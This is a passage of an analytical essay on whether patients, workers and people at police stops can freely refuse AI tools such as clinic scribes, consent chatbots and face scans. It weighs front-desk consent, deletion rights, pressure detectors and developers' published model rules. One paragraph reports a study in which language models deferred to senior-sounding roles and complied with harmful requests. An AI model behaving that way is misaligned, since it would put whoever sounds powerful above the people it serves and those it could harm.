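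NHS England instead wants staff to explain how objecting might affect the patient's care, for example by leaving less time to talk or producing less structured notes. This is more honest if it's true, but the doctor in *Short Visit* says the same thing, and it gives the patient a reason to back down. NHS England adds that staff may be able to resolve the patient's concerns, so she may have to refuse twice. If refusing does shorten the visit, better wording won't solve the problem, because staff must either mislead the patient or put pressure on her. They can make Health PEI's promise truthfully only if somebody changes the schedule.

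### Who types the notes

British Columbia's privacy commissioner tells private clinics, in *PIPA and AI scribes*, that a clinician must be ready to take notes another way whenever a patient declines an AI scribe. Without a decent alternative, refusing means going without care, and the other conditions for free refusal can't make up for that. This argument is very strong, but the evidence for it is indirect. The best evidence is the hiring experiment, where about 5% of applicants quit the interview when the interviewer was an AI, but 22% chose a human when the firm offered one.

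The alternative to using AI can't be identical. If a patient refuses the software, her doctor has to type and so looks at the screen more. She has little ground to complain about that, because it results from doing without the software. She has much more ground if a manager has shortened the appointments of people who refuse.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a clinic has 1,000 visits a week, 15% of patients decline the scribe, and a typed note takes the doctor five minutes longer. The 150 typed notes would take an extra 12.5 staff hours a week, about a third of a full-time job.

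Both assumptions could be far off. If patients refused at Kaiser's rate of under 0.5%, fewer than five would decline, and the clinic would lose less than half an hour. Five minutes may also be too long. Digital Rights Watch cites a study of five US hospitals in which scribes cut documentation time by 16 minutes, or about 10%. That implies a total of about 160 minutes, which sounds like a day's notes, so the saving would be about a minute per visit. At that rate, the 150 refusals would take 2.5 hours. But one minute may be too low, because the average includes doctors who already typed quickly, and a doctor who has stopped writing her own notes, like XY's, may be slow to start again.

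If nobody budgets for the 12.5 hours and ten doctors share the visits equally, each doctor has 15 refusals and 75 extra minutes of typing a week. A doctor who does that typing unpaid in the evening has a reason to hope that patients agree, and some patients will notice. If she types during the visit, a patient with a fifteen-minute appointment loses a third of it. Patients then have good reasons not to refuse, even though nobody meant to penalise refusal.

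If two-thirds of the reluctant patients give in as a result, the clinic will record 50 refusals, or 5%, and the extra typing will take about four hours. A manager looking at those figures will see little demand for visits without the scribe and little reason to pay for them, even though the refusal rate is low partly because the clinic didn't budget for such visits.

The clinic can probably spare the 12.5 hours. On the same assumptions, the scribe saves the doctors about 71 hours a week on the 850 patients who agree. The doctors typed all 1,000 notes before they had the scribe, so refusals reduce the saving but don't add to their original workload. Refusals cause trouble when managers have already filled all the time they expected to save, for instance by booking more patients. A clinic can avoid this by keeping appointments at their old length for people who decline, and by counting only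 the patients who agree when it works out how many more it can see.

A clinic needs some capacity to write notes without an AI scribe even if no patient refuses one. One New York doctor told Lawrence and colleagues that three-quarters of their patients spoke Spanish, which the scribe didn't support. Another doctor left it off because a patient with a heavy accent asked whether it would understand him, and the doctor didn't know.

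Some people who object to AI scribes may not seek care at all. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks organisations to monitor whether any groups of patients hesitate to seek care for this reason. This is a useful check on a clinic's refusal rate, which doesn't count patients who stay away.

### Asking before the visit

Lawrence and colleagues reviewed public documents from healthcare organisations and found that clinicians usually ask for consent during the visit. A patient who objects then has to refuse the person whose help she came for, even when the request is polite. In a script from the University of Calgary, the clinician warns that the draft may contain errors, promises that refusing won't affect the patient's care, and asks, "Do I have your permission to use the AI scribe for this visit?"

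Health PEI's *Resource Guide* (2025) makes the front desk responsible for asking patients about the scribe. Booking staff text or email patients a questionnaire, ideally when they book. Anyone who hasn't answered by the day of the appointment reads a printed notice in the waiting room and then returns to the desk, where staff ask the three questions. Staff must record the answer before the patient goes to the examination room. Patients can also set conditions, such as allowing the scribe only for some types of appointment or only when certain people are in the room.

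Asking early gives patients time to think at home, with nobody waiting for an answer. The evidence that this helps is moderately good but comes from other kinds of request. Fewer strangers complied with Bohns's requests when asked by email or flyer, and the people who chose lotteries felt less pressure when they could decide in private. For scribes, the evidence is mostly opinion. One New York patient wanted the front desk to ask "so the patient doesn't feel pressured into saying yes", but a doctor worried that patients at check-in would answer according to their health literacy and background.

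Lawrence and colleagues recommend a two-step compromise. The clinic explains the scribe before the visit, through the patient portal or the front desk, and the clinician confirms the patient's answer just before recording. Some of the clinicians wanted to have the conversation right before recording, since recording otherwise "feels sneaky somehow". The clinic should record only patients who opt in, and should keep this consent separate from its general forms. Patients might also agree to the scribe for routine visits but not for mental health assessments.

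The same clinicians raised the main objections, one of which is that people sign forms without reading them. When patients haven't filled in the questionnaire, Health PEI has staff ask them whether they have had a chance to read the notice. This is a weak check, because saying yes is easier than going back to read it. But a patient who already knows she objects, as XY did, can still say so in private on a form she hasn't read.

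Clinicians also complained about time. One said that when you're counting every second of a visit, consent plus an explanation is a waste of time. Moving the explanation to reception would still take staff time. If staff spent two minutes with each of the invented clinic's 1,000 patients, that would take 33 hours, far more than the time assumed to be lost to refusals. The clinic would spend this time only once per patient, though, and patients who answer online would need much less help.

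The objection that asking arouses suspicion is harder to assess. One doctor reports that some patients respond, "Why do you have to ask me about this?" People infer danger from a warning, and a separate form for the scribe may make it look riskier than everything the general form covers. This might partly explain why agreement in the same study fell from 82% to 55% after a fuller description, but the added details are sensible things to worry about, and a clinic that avoids suspicion by not asking leaves its patients unaware of them.

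The second step has a further problem. The clinician's question gives a patient who has said yes a useful chance to reconsider, but for a patient who has said no, it is a second request from the person she finds hardest to refuse. XY gave in at that point. Clinicians should therefore confirm a yes but not ask again after a no. A few patients who misread the form would then miss out on a scribe they'd have liked, but they could raise it themselves. Lawrence and colleagues' recommendation is sensible, but they based it on interviews and a survey rather than a trial of the procedure, so there is little evidence yet about how patients would answer.

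### What the doctor learns from a refusal

Asking at the front desk helps less if the answer then appears on the doctor's screen. Health PEI recommends displaying it at the top of the patient's chart, where all staff can see it. That prevents anyone from recording a patient who refused and spares her from answering again, but the doctor also learns of her refusal before meeting her.

*Front Desk* avoids this because the software is sometimes off for other reasons. A clinic could arrange that deliberately, but it would give patients little protection. If the invented clinic switched the scribe off at random for a tenth of the patients who agreed, it would be off for 85 of their visits, as well as the 150 where the patient declined. A doctor who found the scribe off could infer a 64% chance that the patient had refused, and the random visits would add another seven hours of typing. A smaller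 clinic would find the extra typing even harder to justify.

The lottery experiments support the general idea of letting people answer privately, but they don't measure how much a patient gains if the doctor can still guess the answer. Hiding the answer may be more useful at work, where a union or works council could collect the answers and give the manager only the total. Even then, staff must be able to refuse the system without anyone noticing, which rules out a face scanner at the entrance.

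If the doctor will know that a patient refused, her response matters. Giving patients ready-made words had only a small effect in the phone experiments. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), written for Californian doctors' offices, scripts the clinician's reply instead. When a patient declines, she answers, "No problem at all. We'll continue without the recording." This is more common sense than a tested remedy, but it avoids questions like "Is there something specific you're concerned about?" The guide also has the clinician tell the patient beforehand that declining is fine, which is necessary because a kind reply can't reassure someone who was too afraid to refuse.

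A clinic also needs to record a refusal so that staff respect it, but it doesn't need to record the patient's reasons, an account of the conversation, or any comment on their attitude. Patients' fear of being labeled "difficult" is well documented, though the surveys didn't measure whether doctors treat people worse for refusing. Health PEI's form has a notes field, which is useful for a patient's conditions but could also hold a remark that stays on file for years.

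A record can also show consent that the patient never gave. Digital Rights Watch spoke to a father who discovered during his son's appointment that the doctor was using a scribe. Nobody had asked him, but the case note he later received stated that he had consented. Jose Saucedo alleges in his lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare that his record also falsely stated he had consented. Clinics could reduce the risk by having a person enter the patient's answer, as Health PEI does, instead of using a template that assumes agreement.

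### Stopping the recording and taking it back

Patients can't always tell in advance what they will want to say. Health PEI's *AI Scribe Privacy Notice* therefore lets them refuse the scribe before or during a visit, for one visit or for all of them. James Bigham's patients in Wisconsin find that a visible pause control makes this easier. The evidence that patients use such a right comes mostly from doctors' recollections, including one of the Toronto patient who asked for the scribe to be turned off partway through. A patient who asks for a pause also alerts the doctor that something sensitive is coming, though this matters less when the patient is about to tell her anyway.

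Withdrawing consent after the visit is more complicated. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care tells clinicians to stop recording and delete any data and outputs. Under NHS England's approach, a late refusal applies only to future use of the scribe, although the patient can separately object to continued storage of what it recorded. The Australian approach protects patients better, but the doctor still needs some record of the visit and may have to rewrite the note from memory.

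Deletion may also be incomplete. Digital Rights Watch reviewed seven scribe companies and found that many use personal information, or data without names, to train their AI. Heidi Health, one of the seven, told the group that it doesn't. A clinic can erase a recording, but removing what a model has learned from it is much harder. So the right to withdraw protects patients more if the clinic's contract forbids training from the start.

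Some patients would be better off keeping the recording, because it could show that the note is wrong or that nobody asked for consent. Unlike the patients in the Washington case, patients in England have a right to copies of any recording or transcript that the clinic still holds, and NHS England tells organisations to pause deletion once someone has requested a copy. Clinics could let patients who withdraw choose whether to get a copy before the recording is deleted.

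Consent should also expire when the software changes. Some scribes now suggest diagnoses and treatments, and British Columbia's commissioner doesn't accept that consent to transcription covers those features. OIPC advises clinics to require vendors to get permission before installing updates, and to tell patients about changes that affect their data so that they can decide again. Health PEI makes clinics ask again when a child whose parent consented turns 18. Using a recording for a purpose the patient didn't agree to can be a crime. Gerke and Simon describe a US chiropractor whose patients had signed forms allowing recording for medical purposes. A court convicted him under the Wiretap Act because he used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment.

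### Leaving the scribe off without asking

In some visits, asking for consent does harm. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen and his colleagues, whom Lawrence and colleagues cite, argue that discussions of violence by a partner may be unsuitable for an AI scribe. Suppose a woman's violent partner comes with her to the clinic. She can't safely explain why she would rather not be recorded, and if she refuses, he may wonder what she plans to say. Under British Columbia's guidance, staff would also need the partner's consent, because the scribe might pick up his voice.

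NHS England leaves the use of AI scribes in "highly sensitive conversations" to the clinician's professional judgement. This allows for cases no rule would foresee, but it relies on the clinician suspecting domestic violence, and switching the scribe off halfway through an appointment could alert the partner. A rule would be more predictable. A clinic could leave the scribe off in all appointments of certain kinds, such as sexual health visits, and whenever staff plan to ask about safety at home, so that no patient has to stand out by refusing.

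A rule won't cover every disclosure, since a patient who came in about a sore wrist may, while the scribe is running, say how she hurt it. The clinician then needs to be able to stop and delete the recording without a long discussion. Some patients may want an exact record of what they said, perhaps because they expect to go to court, so the rule should stop staff from asking to record but let patients request it themselves.

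The reasons for such a rule are good, but the evidence consists mainly of expert opinion and patients' predictions that they would censor themselves. A scribe may deter few abused patients from disclosing. But leaving it off adds only a few minutes of typing, and a patient who never discloses abuse could come to serious harm.

### At a police stop

Most of these conditions depend on features of a clinic that a police stop doesn't have, including an appointment, a reception desk and staff who don't report to the person asking.

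| Condition | Whether it can hold at a police stop |
|---|---|
| An equally good alternative | Sometimes, if refusing a search ends the matter, or if the officer can check a person's identity another way |
| A request made earlier or by someone else | No, because nobody books a stop and a second officer has the same powers |
| An answer the officer doesn't see | No, because the officer has to know whether to go ahead |
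| Ready words for refusing | Yes |
| Stopping and deletion | Partly, because police can delete a picture, but an officer can't forget what a search has found |
| No record held against the person | Partly, because police can count refusals without keeping names |
| A rule against asking | Yes |

A roadside police stop can't meet the conditions meant to spare people from refusing someone powerful to their face. Even if the officer is polite, offers the driver ready words for declining and means them, the driver is still alone with someone who can arrest him.

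An equally good alternative is possible but rare. At an airport, a traveller who declines the face scan can show her ID to an officer, because the agency has kept staff at the checkpoint to check it. An officer on the street could likewise check a driving licence. But if the alternative to a handheld scan is a trip to the police station, as London's mayor implied, the person is choosing between a scan and something close to an arrest. The police may still have good grounds for offering the scan, but they shouldn't call the person's consent free.

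A rule against asking is the condition police can meet most fully. It could forbid officers to request a search unless they already have some reason to suspect that person, or forbid consent searches altogether. The evidence for it is better than for most of the clinic's conditions because it comes from real stops. Fayetteville's officers lost little by giving up most of their consent searches, but Durham's officers reported many more searches on probable cause instead. A supervisor or court would therefore need to check the grounds officers give for searching without consent.

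## Whether AI systems or their deployers should detect doubtful consent

Whether a person can freely refuse AI use depends mostly on other people, such as someone with time to type, a receptionist who asks early, or a supervisor who forbids officers to ask. The AI system could do part of this work. It is often present when someone asks for consent, and many systems can now hold a conversation, so one could explain itself to a patient, check that she understood, and perhaps notice that she sounds unwilling.

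Checking understanding, noticing pressure and acting on a doubtful yes aren't equally hard. Checking understanding means comparing a patient's answers with a document, while noticing pressure means working out why she said yes. Acting on a doubtful yes is mostly a policy choice between asking again, switching the system off and doing nothing. Researchers have run several randomised trials on understanding but have hardly studied pressure. Those trials concerned consent to surgery, tests or research, and none had a chatbot check consent to an AI system such as a scribe, so they apply to such checks only by analogy.

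### Chatbots that explain and quiz

Xiao and colleagues built a chatbot named Rumi that takes people through the consent form for an online survey (*Inform the uninformed*, 2023). They randomly gave 238 Americans either Rumi or the same text as an ordinary form. To find out who had read it, they planted two odd phrases in the text, one about an orange cat and one about a blue background, and later asked which colours people remembered. Rumi's users remembered more and did better on questions about the study, such as how to withdraw. But they took nearly eight minutes, compared with just over one minute for people given the form, so part of the gain may have come from slowing them down.

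Rumi's users also felt on a more equal footing with the researcher. This doesn't show that their consent was more voluntary, because the questions were about trust, partnership and a sense of control, not about how hard it would be to refuse. Only two people turned the study down outright, both of them Rumi users, which is far too few to show anything. The participants were also paid volunteers on a website, with little to fear from a researcher they would never meet.

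Patients have more at stake, and the evidence on them is thinner. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, only five of which involved a chatbot in getting consent. In a Turkish trial, patients who could ask GPT-3 questions understood the risks of a heart-artery scan better than patients who went through the usual consent process with a doctor. In a Canadian trial, some men talked to GPT-4 before their vasectomy appointment. Their doctors rated their understanding at 8.8, compared with 6.7 for men who hadn't, and their appointments were about three minutes shorter. But that score is the doctors' own judgment, and Schlund and Bohns found that people who ask for consent overestimate how well informed the other person feels.

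Gan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, followed 55 Chinese patients through knee replacements. Patients whose surgeon used GPT-4 to help answer questions were less anxious and more satisfied. Nobody tested what the patients knew, so they may have been better informed or just better reassured. The trial admitted only patients with a younger relative present at the consent conversation. A relative can support a frightened patient or push her into an operation, and a chatbot can't tell which from a typed question.

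Chatbots also get things wrong. Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, studied 36 hip-replacement patients in Berlin. For two of the three groups, a doctor typed the patients' questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers. With ordinary ChatGPT, 15 of 39 answers contained something false or misleading. When ChatGPT had the hospital's own document and instructions to use nothing else, 5 of 52 did, and four of those five concerned matters the document didn't cover. One of the worst errors was saying that a dislocated hip should be X-rayed after the joint is put back in, when doctors need the X-ray beforehand to rule out a fracture.

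The doctors corrected these errors before the consultation ended, but a patient using a chatbot on their phone couldn't rely on that. The study was small and not randomised (the first twelve patients got no chatbot, the next twelve got ordinary ChatGPT, and so on). Still, patients with the better chatbot asked 52 questions in total, compared with 20 from those without one. People may find it easier to ask something that sounds stupid when a machine supplies the answer, even if the doctor types the question.

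Newer models write better text, but it still contains invented information. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compared consent documents by DeepSeek-V4-pro with doctors' own documents for 70 rheumatology patients in Beijing. Specialists who didn't know which was which preferred the AI's, with a median score of 60 against 50. But 27% of the AI's documents contained hallucinated information, and none of the doctors' did. Simplifying a document can also make it worse. A Korean study of liver surgery, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, found that AI editing shortened the sentences but lowered reviewers' opinion of how the document described the risks.

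A chatbot can explain a procedure without checking that the patient has understood it. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* reports that several chatbots answered questions about common cancer operations in monologues. Only ChatGPT offered to help with understanding, in one of its six answers. Developers could fix this by instructing the model to use teach-back, in which the patient explains the procedure in her own words and the model corrects her. A review summarised in MRCT Center's *Large Language Models in Informed Consent* (2026) includes teach-back among the uses researchers are exploring, and lists made-up facts, omissions and demographic bias among the main ways such tools fail.

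A quiz based on a consent document can't show whether a patient understands what the document leaves out. JMIR's *Decoding Informed Consent* describes 114 consent documents for clinical trials of AI, of which 58% left out the type of AI or what it was for, and 18% mentioned no risks. A patient could answer every question about one of those documents correctly without knowing what she had agreed to. The same could happen with an AI scribe's privacy notice that doesn't mention product development.

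### Questions a consent chatbot won't answer

The chatbot in *RESPECT* (Giorgi, Ryan and Kim, 2026) was designed with more care than most to avoid steering people. It answers questions about a research study from an approved set of answers and declines questions it shouldn't answer, including any about whether to take part, since even a well-meant answer could sway someone. In a test with 100 unsuitable questions, it declined 97, while an ordinary language model given the consent form declined 90. But it also declined 11 of 36 suitable questions, all of which the ordinary model answered. The researchers tested the system on written questions, not with real participants.

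Their caution is sensible, since a company that wants volunteers could easily build a chatbot to recruit them. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, suggest as a rule of thumb that a chatbot should be no more persuasive than a human researcher. They add that this can at least be checked, because a chatbot, unlike most private conversations with a researcher, leaves a transcript.

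But suppose a participant types, "Will my doctor be annoyed if I say no?" The question is about her decision, and the consent form is unlikely to answer it. Under Giorgi and colleagues' rules, the system should reply that it doesn't know and refer her to the study team, who may be the people she is afraid of annoying. A chatbot will rarely get a clearer sign of pressure. It would be better to tell her truthfully who sees a refusal and what happens next, which is possible only if the organisation has settled those things beforehand.

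### Hearing pressure in a conversation

Most people under pressure won't ask such a helpful question, so software would have to infer the pressure from the conversation. There is little evidence that it can. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) tested whether language models could identify types of manipulation in dialogue. The models did poorly on denial, evasion, feigned innocence and rationalisation. With every method tested, they found at most 14% of the examples of any of these four types, and at most 26% of their flags were right.

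Models have improved a great deal since May 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But detecting doubtful consent is a different task from detecting feigned innocence, which a careful reader can learn to spot in a person's words. Nobody manipulated XY in that way. A transcript of XY's visit would show an assistant's remark about what most patients do, a pleasant question from the doctor, and a yes.

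*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) comes closer to the subject of power, but it tests how models behave, not what they notice. Models played pairs of unequal roles, such as a principal and a teacher, in more than a thousand conversations. Most of them reproduced some of the effects that status has on people. In several, the effects on persuasion and on compliance with harmful requests were strongest in the opening turns and then faded. Language models have therefore absorbed something about how people talk to their superiors, which might help them recognise deference in others, though nobody has shown that it does. It could also make a model more inclined to go along with whoever sounds senior, and so less reliable at judging whether someone else's consent is doubtful.

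The phone experiments suggest that even improved models will miss some reluctance, because software can't detect what a person doesn't show in words or actions. Hardly any of the students voiced unease or objected. If many of them were unwilling, as Sommers and Bohns suspect, they hid it from an experimenter standing in front of them.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose, generously, that a detector catches 80% of people who agree unwillingly and wrongly flags only 10% of people who agree willingly. Its usefulness depends heavily on how many people are unwilling. The table uses assumed figures for 1,000 people who have all said yes.

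| | If 15% are unwilling | If 2% are unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling people | 150 | 20 |
| Unwilling people flagged | 120 | 16 |
| Unwilling people missed | 30 | 4 |
| Willing people flagged by mistake | 85 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 59% | 14% |

If 15% of the patients who agree to a scribe are unwilling, slightly more than half of the detector's flags are right, but if only 2% are, the same detector is wrong in six flags out of seven. The surveys suggest that around a fifth of patients have some reluctance about scribes, but that includes people who would happily go along with one, so 15% may be high for an ordinary clinic. A clinic that already offers a decent visit without the scribe might be nearer 2%, since most of its reluctant patients will have refused. The detector's flags would therefore be least reliable in the clinics that had done the most to make refusal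 easy.

An average error rate can also hide which people are wrongly flagged most often. Suppose 85 of the 850 willing people have a stammer, have an illness that stiffens the face, or are speaking their second language, and the detector wrongly flags 40% of them, or 34 people. If it wrongly flags only 51 of the other 765, about 7%, the developer can still truthfully advertise an overall error rate of 10%. Deference also sounds different in different cultures, and in some a polite yes comes with a show of hesitation.

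The people the detector misses may be worse off than they would be without it. When 15% are unwilling, 30 of the 795 people it does not flag agreed against their will. Each of them has a record that software analyzed the conversation and did not flag a problem. American courts already treat an officer's polite tone as evidence that consent was voluntary, and a machine's clean result would be harder to dispute.

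A clinic could more simply send all 1,000 people a private question, regardless of how they sounded. The detector reduces the number of people asked to 205, but it misses 30 who needed the question. If the question is a text message that costs almost nothing, sending 795 fewer is a poor reason to analyse everybody's voice.

### For and against a system that watches

One argument for giving the job to software is that people do it badly. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 550 British surgeons in which nearly half finished their consent discussions in ten minutes or less. Software doesn't have to hurry to the next patient, and it can repeat an explanation as often as needed. It can also question the patient at home, where she can refuse without disappointing anyone in person. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) draws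 on recent philosophy in which even an independent decision depends on other people and sources of information, and a chatbot could be another such support.

People don't seem to give much weight to the extra time and privacy that software allows when they judge whether consent is valid. Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues showed 376 people in Britain the same conversation about a gallbladder operation. Some read that the patient had it with the surgeon or a junior doctor, in ten minutes on the morning of the operation. Others read that the patient had it with an AI app, available at home for two weeks beforehand. Of those who read about the app, 63% rated the validity of the consent in the top band, compared with 86% for the surgeon and 89% for the junior doctor. The participants trusted doctors far more than medical AI, which may have outweighed the other differences. Most still thought consent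 through the app was valid, and the researchers assumed throughout that a clinician would judge whether the patient was acting voluntarily.

Software may also influence people's answers when it asks for consent. Refusing it ought to be less embarrassing than refusing a person, as the phone experiments implied, but that depends on what the software is like. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) collects experiments on social robots, which smile, hesitate and hold a person's gaze. In one experiment, people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it adapted its script to their cultural background. People can also be more compliant with a robot in the room than with a character on a screen. Berzuk and colleagues doubt that knowing how a robot works is enough to let people resist it. A private question about consent should therefore probably be asked in plain text,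 without a friendly voice or a face.

The most awkward objection is that, to detect a patient's hesitation, the software has to listen before she has agreed to it. In a state where everyone must consent to a recording, that could be the offence her consent was meant to prevent. Developers could reduce the problem by analysing the sound on the doctor's phone and storing nothing, but the patient would still have to trust that they were doing so.

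Analysing her voice also creates new information about her. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, point out that consent rules usually cover the data an organisation collects but often neglect what it infers. Their example is the American retailer Target, which used software to infer from a teenager's shopping that she was pregnant and sent her advertisements for baby products before her father knew. Recording that a patient "seemed afraid to refuse" is the same kind of inference, and her agreement to a transcript does not cover it.

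Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. So an employer can't scan workers' faces for signs that they consented reluctantly. Legislators reasoned that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that employees and pupils are on the weaker side of an imbalance of power. Both reasons apply directly to detecting doubtful consent.

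The European Commission's guidelines interpret the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, but not from the meaning of written words. The ban probably wouldn't cover software that read a worker's typed answer to a consent question, though the GDPR would still apply. A hospital might be allowed to analyse a patient's voice if it told her, because patients aren't at work, but the recording would also contain the voice of the doctor, who is at work.

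A detector can also overrule people who meant what they said. The patient who agrees because the doctor looks tired has made a choice that Colburn would call voluntary, though she might well sound reluctant. If the software refuses to proceed because she hesitated, it overrides her decision. Some pressure also comes from people other than the asker. If a woman's violent partner is in the room, an on-screen message suggesting that she may not be agreeing freely could put her in danger.

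At a police stop, an AI system's warning that someone seems reluctant to consent would appear on the phone of the officer they are afraid of. The officer might back off, or might suspect them of hiding something.

### What developers' rules promise users

The companies behind the large models publish rules on how a model should treat people whose interests differ from those of the business using it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models distinguishes users, who talk to Claude, from operators, the businesses that build products on it. Operators can limit what Claude does and discusses, but they can't turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. It also shouldn't deceive or manipulate users in ways that harm them, or help with clearly illegal acts against them, such as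 collecting their data without authorisation.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds the product, then the user's. In one of its examples, a business has told the model not to help customers cancel their subscriptions. The model can decline to handle the cancellation, but it should still tell the customer where to cancel.

These rules would do some good in a consent chatbot. A clinic could keep the chatbot from discussing the clinic's contract with a scribe vendor, but under Anthropic's rules the chatbot should admit that there is something it can't discuss. It also shouldn't claim that the recording is compulsory when it isn't. But neither document requires a model to look for signs that someone feels pressured, and neither can make the clinic provide a visit without AI.

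The rules also protect users, but in a recorded visit the user is usually the doctor, not the patient. The model receives a transcript that quotes the patient, along with an instruction to turn it into a note. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to care about the interests of people who aren't giving it instructions, but Claude owes them less than it owes a user. These documents hardly affect the face-matching apps that police and immigration agents use, because those apps are a different sort of software.

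Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, but models don't always behave that way. A patient misled by a chatbot would have to rely on ordinary law.

### What to do about a doubtful yes

Someone who suspects that a yes was unwilling, whether because of software, a receptionist's impression or a patient's odd question, could respond in several ways. These differ in how much they help, how much they burden people who really agreed, and who finds out.

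| Response | If the person was unwilling | If the person was willing | Who learns of the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause before starting | Gets more time, with the same person waiting | Waits a little | Everyone in the room |
| Ask again privately | Can say no to a screen | Answers one more question | Nobody in the room, if the clinic keeps the answer from them |
| Use no AI | Gets the visit they wanted | Loses a tool they had agreed to | The doctor can guess |
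| Report totals to an auditor | Gets no help this time | Notices nothing | The auditor, without names |

A pause takes little time, but it mainly helps people who agreed out of habit. Asking again privately is better for people who agreed out of embarrassment. Asking before the visit can prevent the recording, while asking afterwards can only get it deleted, when XY has already gone home without mentioning the mushrooms.

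Defaulting to no AI protects unwilling people best but burdens everyone else most. If a typed note takes five extra minutes, as assumed earlier, the false alarms alone would add seven or eight hours of typing per 1,000 patients, depending on the version of the example, and would deny AI to 85 or 98 people who had freely accepted it. The default is easier to justify as a general rule for certain kinds of visit than as a response to one patient's tone of voice.

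An unreliable detector looks most useful for reporting to an auditor, because errors that are intolerable when judging one person matter less when comparing clinics. With the assumed figures, the share of patients flagged is 10% plus 0.7 times the share who are unwilling. The detector would flag 20.5% of patients at a clinic where 15% are unwilling, and 11.4% at one where 2% are. With 1,000 patients at each, chance would almost never produce a gap that wide. An auditor could see that something was wrong at the first clinic without knowing which patients were unwilling.

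The comparison is misleading if the detector makes more mistakes with one clinic's patients than with another's. At a clinic where 2% of patients are unwilling, the detector would also flag 20.5% if it wrongly flagged about 19% of the willing ones, as it might in a district where many people speak a second language. The auditor could then investigate a good clinic because it has immigrant patients. An anonymous survey avoids this problem without analysing anybody's voice, and Stanford found its reluctant patients by asking them.

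### Why the duty belongs mainly to the deployer

The deployer controls the useful part of each of these responses. The software can't add five minutes to an appointment, assign someone to type the notes or stop a manager from holding a refusal against an employee. If a clinic provides none of these, a doctor with even a perfect detector would learn only that her patient is unwilling, and would have nothing better to offer. A clinic that provides all of them has much less doubtful consent to detect.

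Professional bodies and ethicists tend to hold the professionals who use AI responsible for consent. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, from an association of colorectal surgeons in Britain and Ireland, maintains that surgeons can't delegate their legal and ethical duties over consent to AI. It also recommends separate consent for treatment, for sharing data and for developing AI tools. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues would hold researchers as accountable for a chatbot's consent conversation as for one of their own, including when it misses signs of hesitation that a person would have seen. They accept that this standard may put some researchers off using chatbots. Under the GDPR, an organisation likewise can't pass the burden of proving consent to its software supplier.

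Deployers usually want people to consent. A clinic that has paid for an AI scribe and filled the time it saves has little reason to look for patients who wish they had refused, and an employer has even less reason to look for reluctant staff. This is a good argument for giving some of the work of detecting doubtful consent to an outsider, such as a regulator, a union or a patients' group that runs the anonymous survey and publishes the results. It is a weaker argument for giving that work to the AI system, because the deployer is the vendor's customer, and a vendor whose product kept flagging patients as unwilling would soon be under pressure to make it less sensitive.

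Developers still have duties of their own, since they decide what the deployer can easily do. They can take several steps that don't require anyone to guess what a patient is feeling. They can build a pause button that patients can see, a delete function that works, and a setting that sends the consent question to the patient's phone and keeps the answer from the doctor until she needs it. They can also make the software ask again when an update changes what it does with the data, and avoid tricks such as a large "accept" button beside a tiny link for declining.

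At a police stop, neither the software nor the officer can offer an alternative, so the duty falls on whoever writes the rules about when officers may ask for consent.
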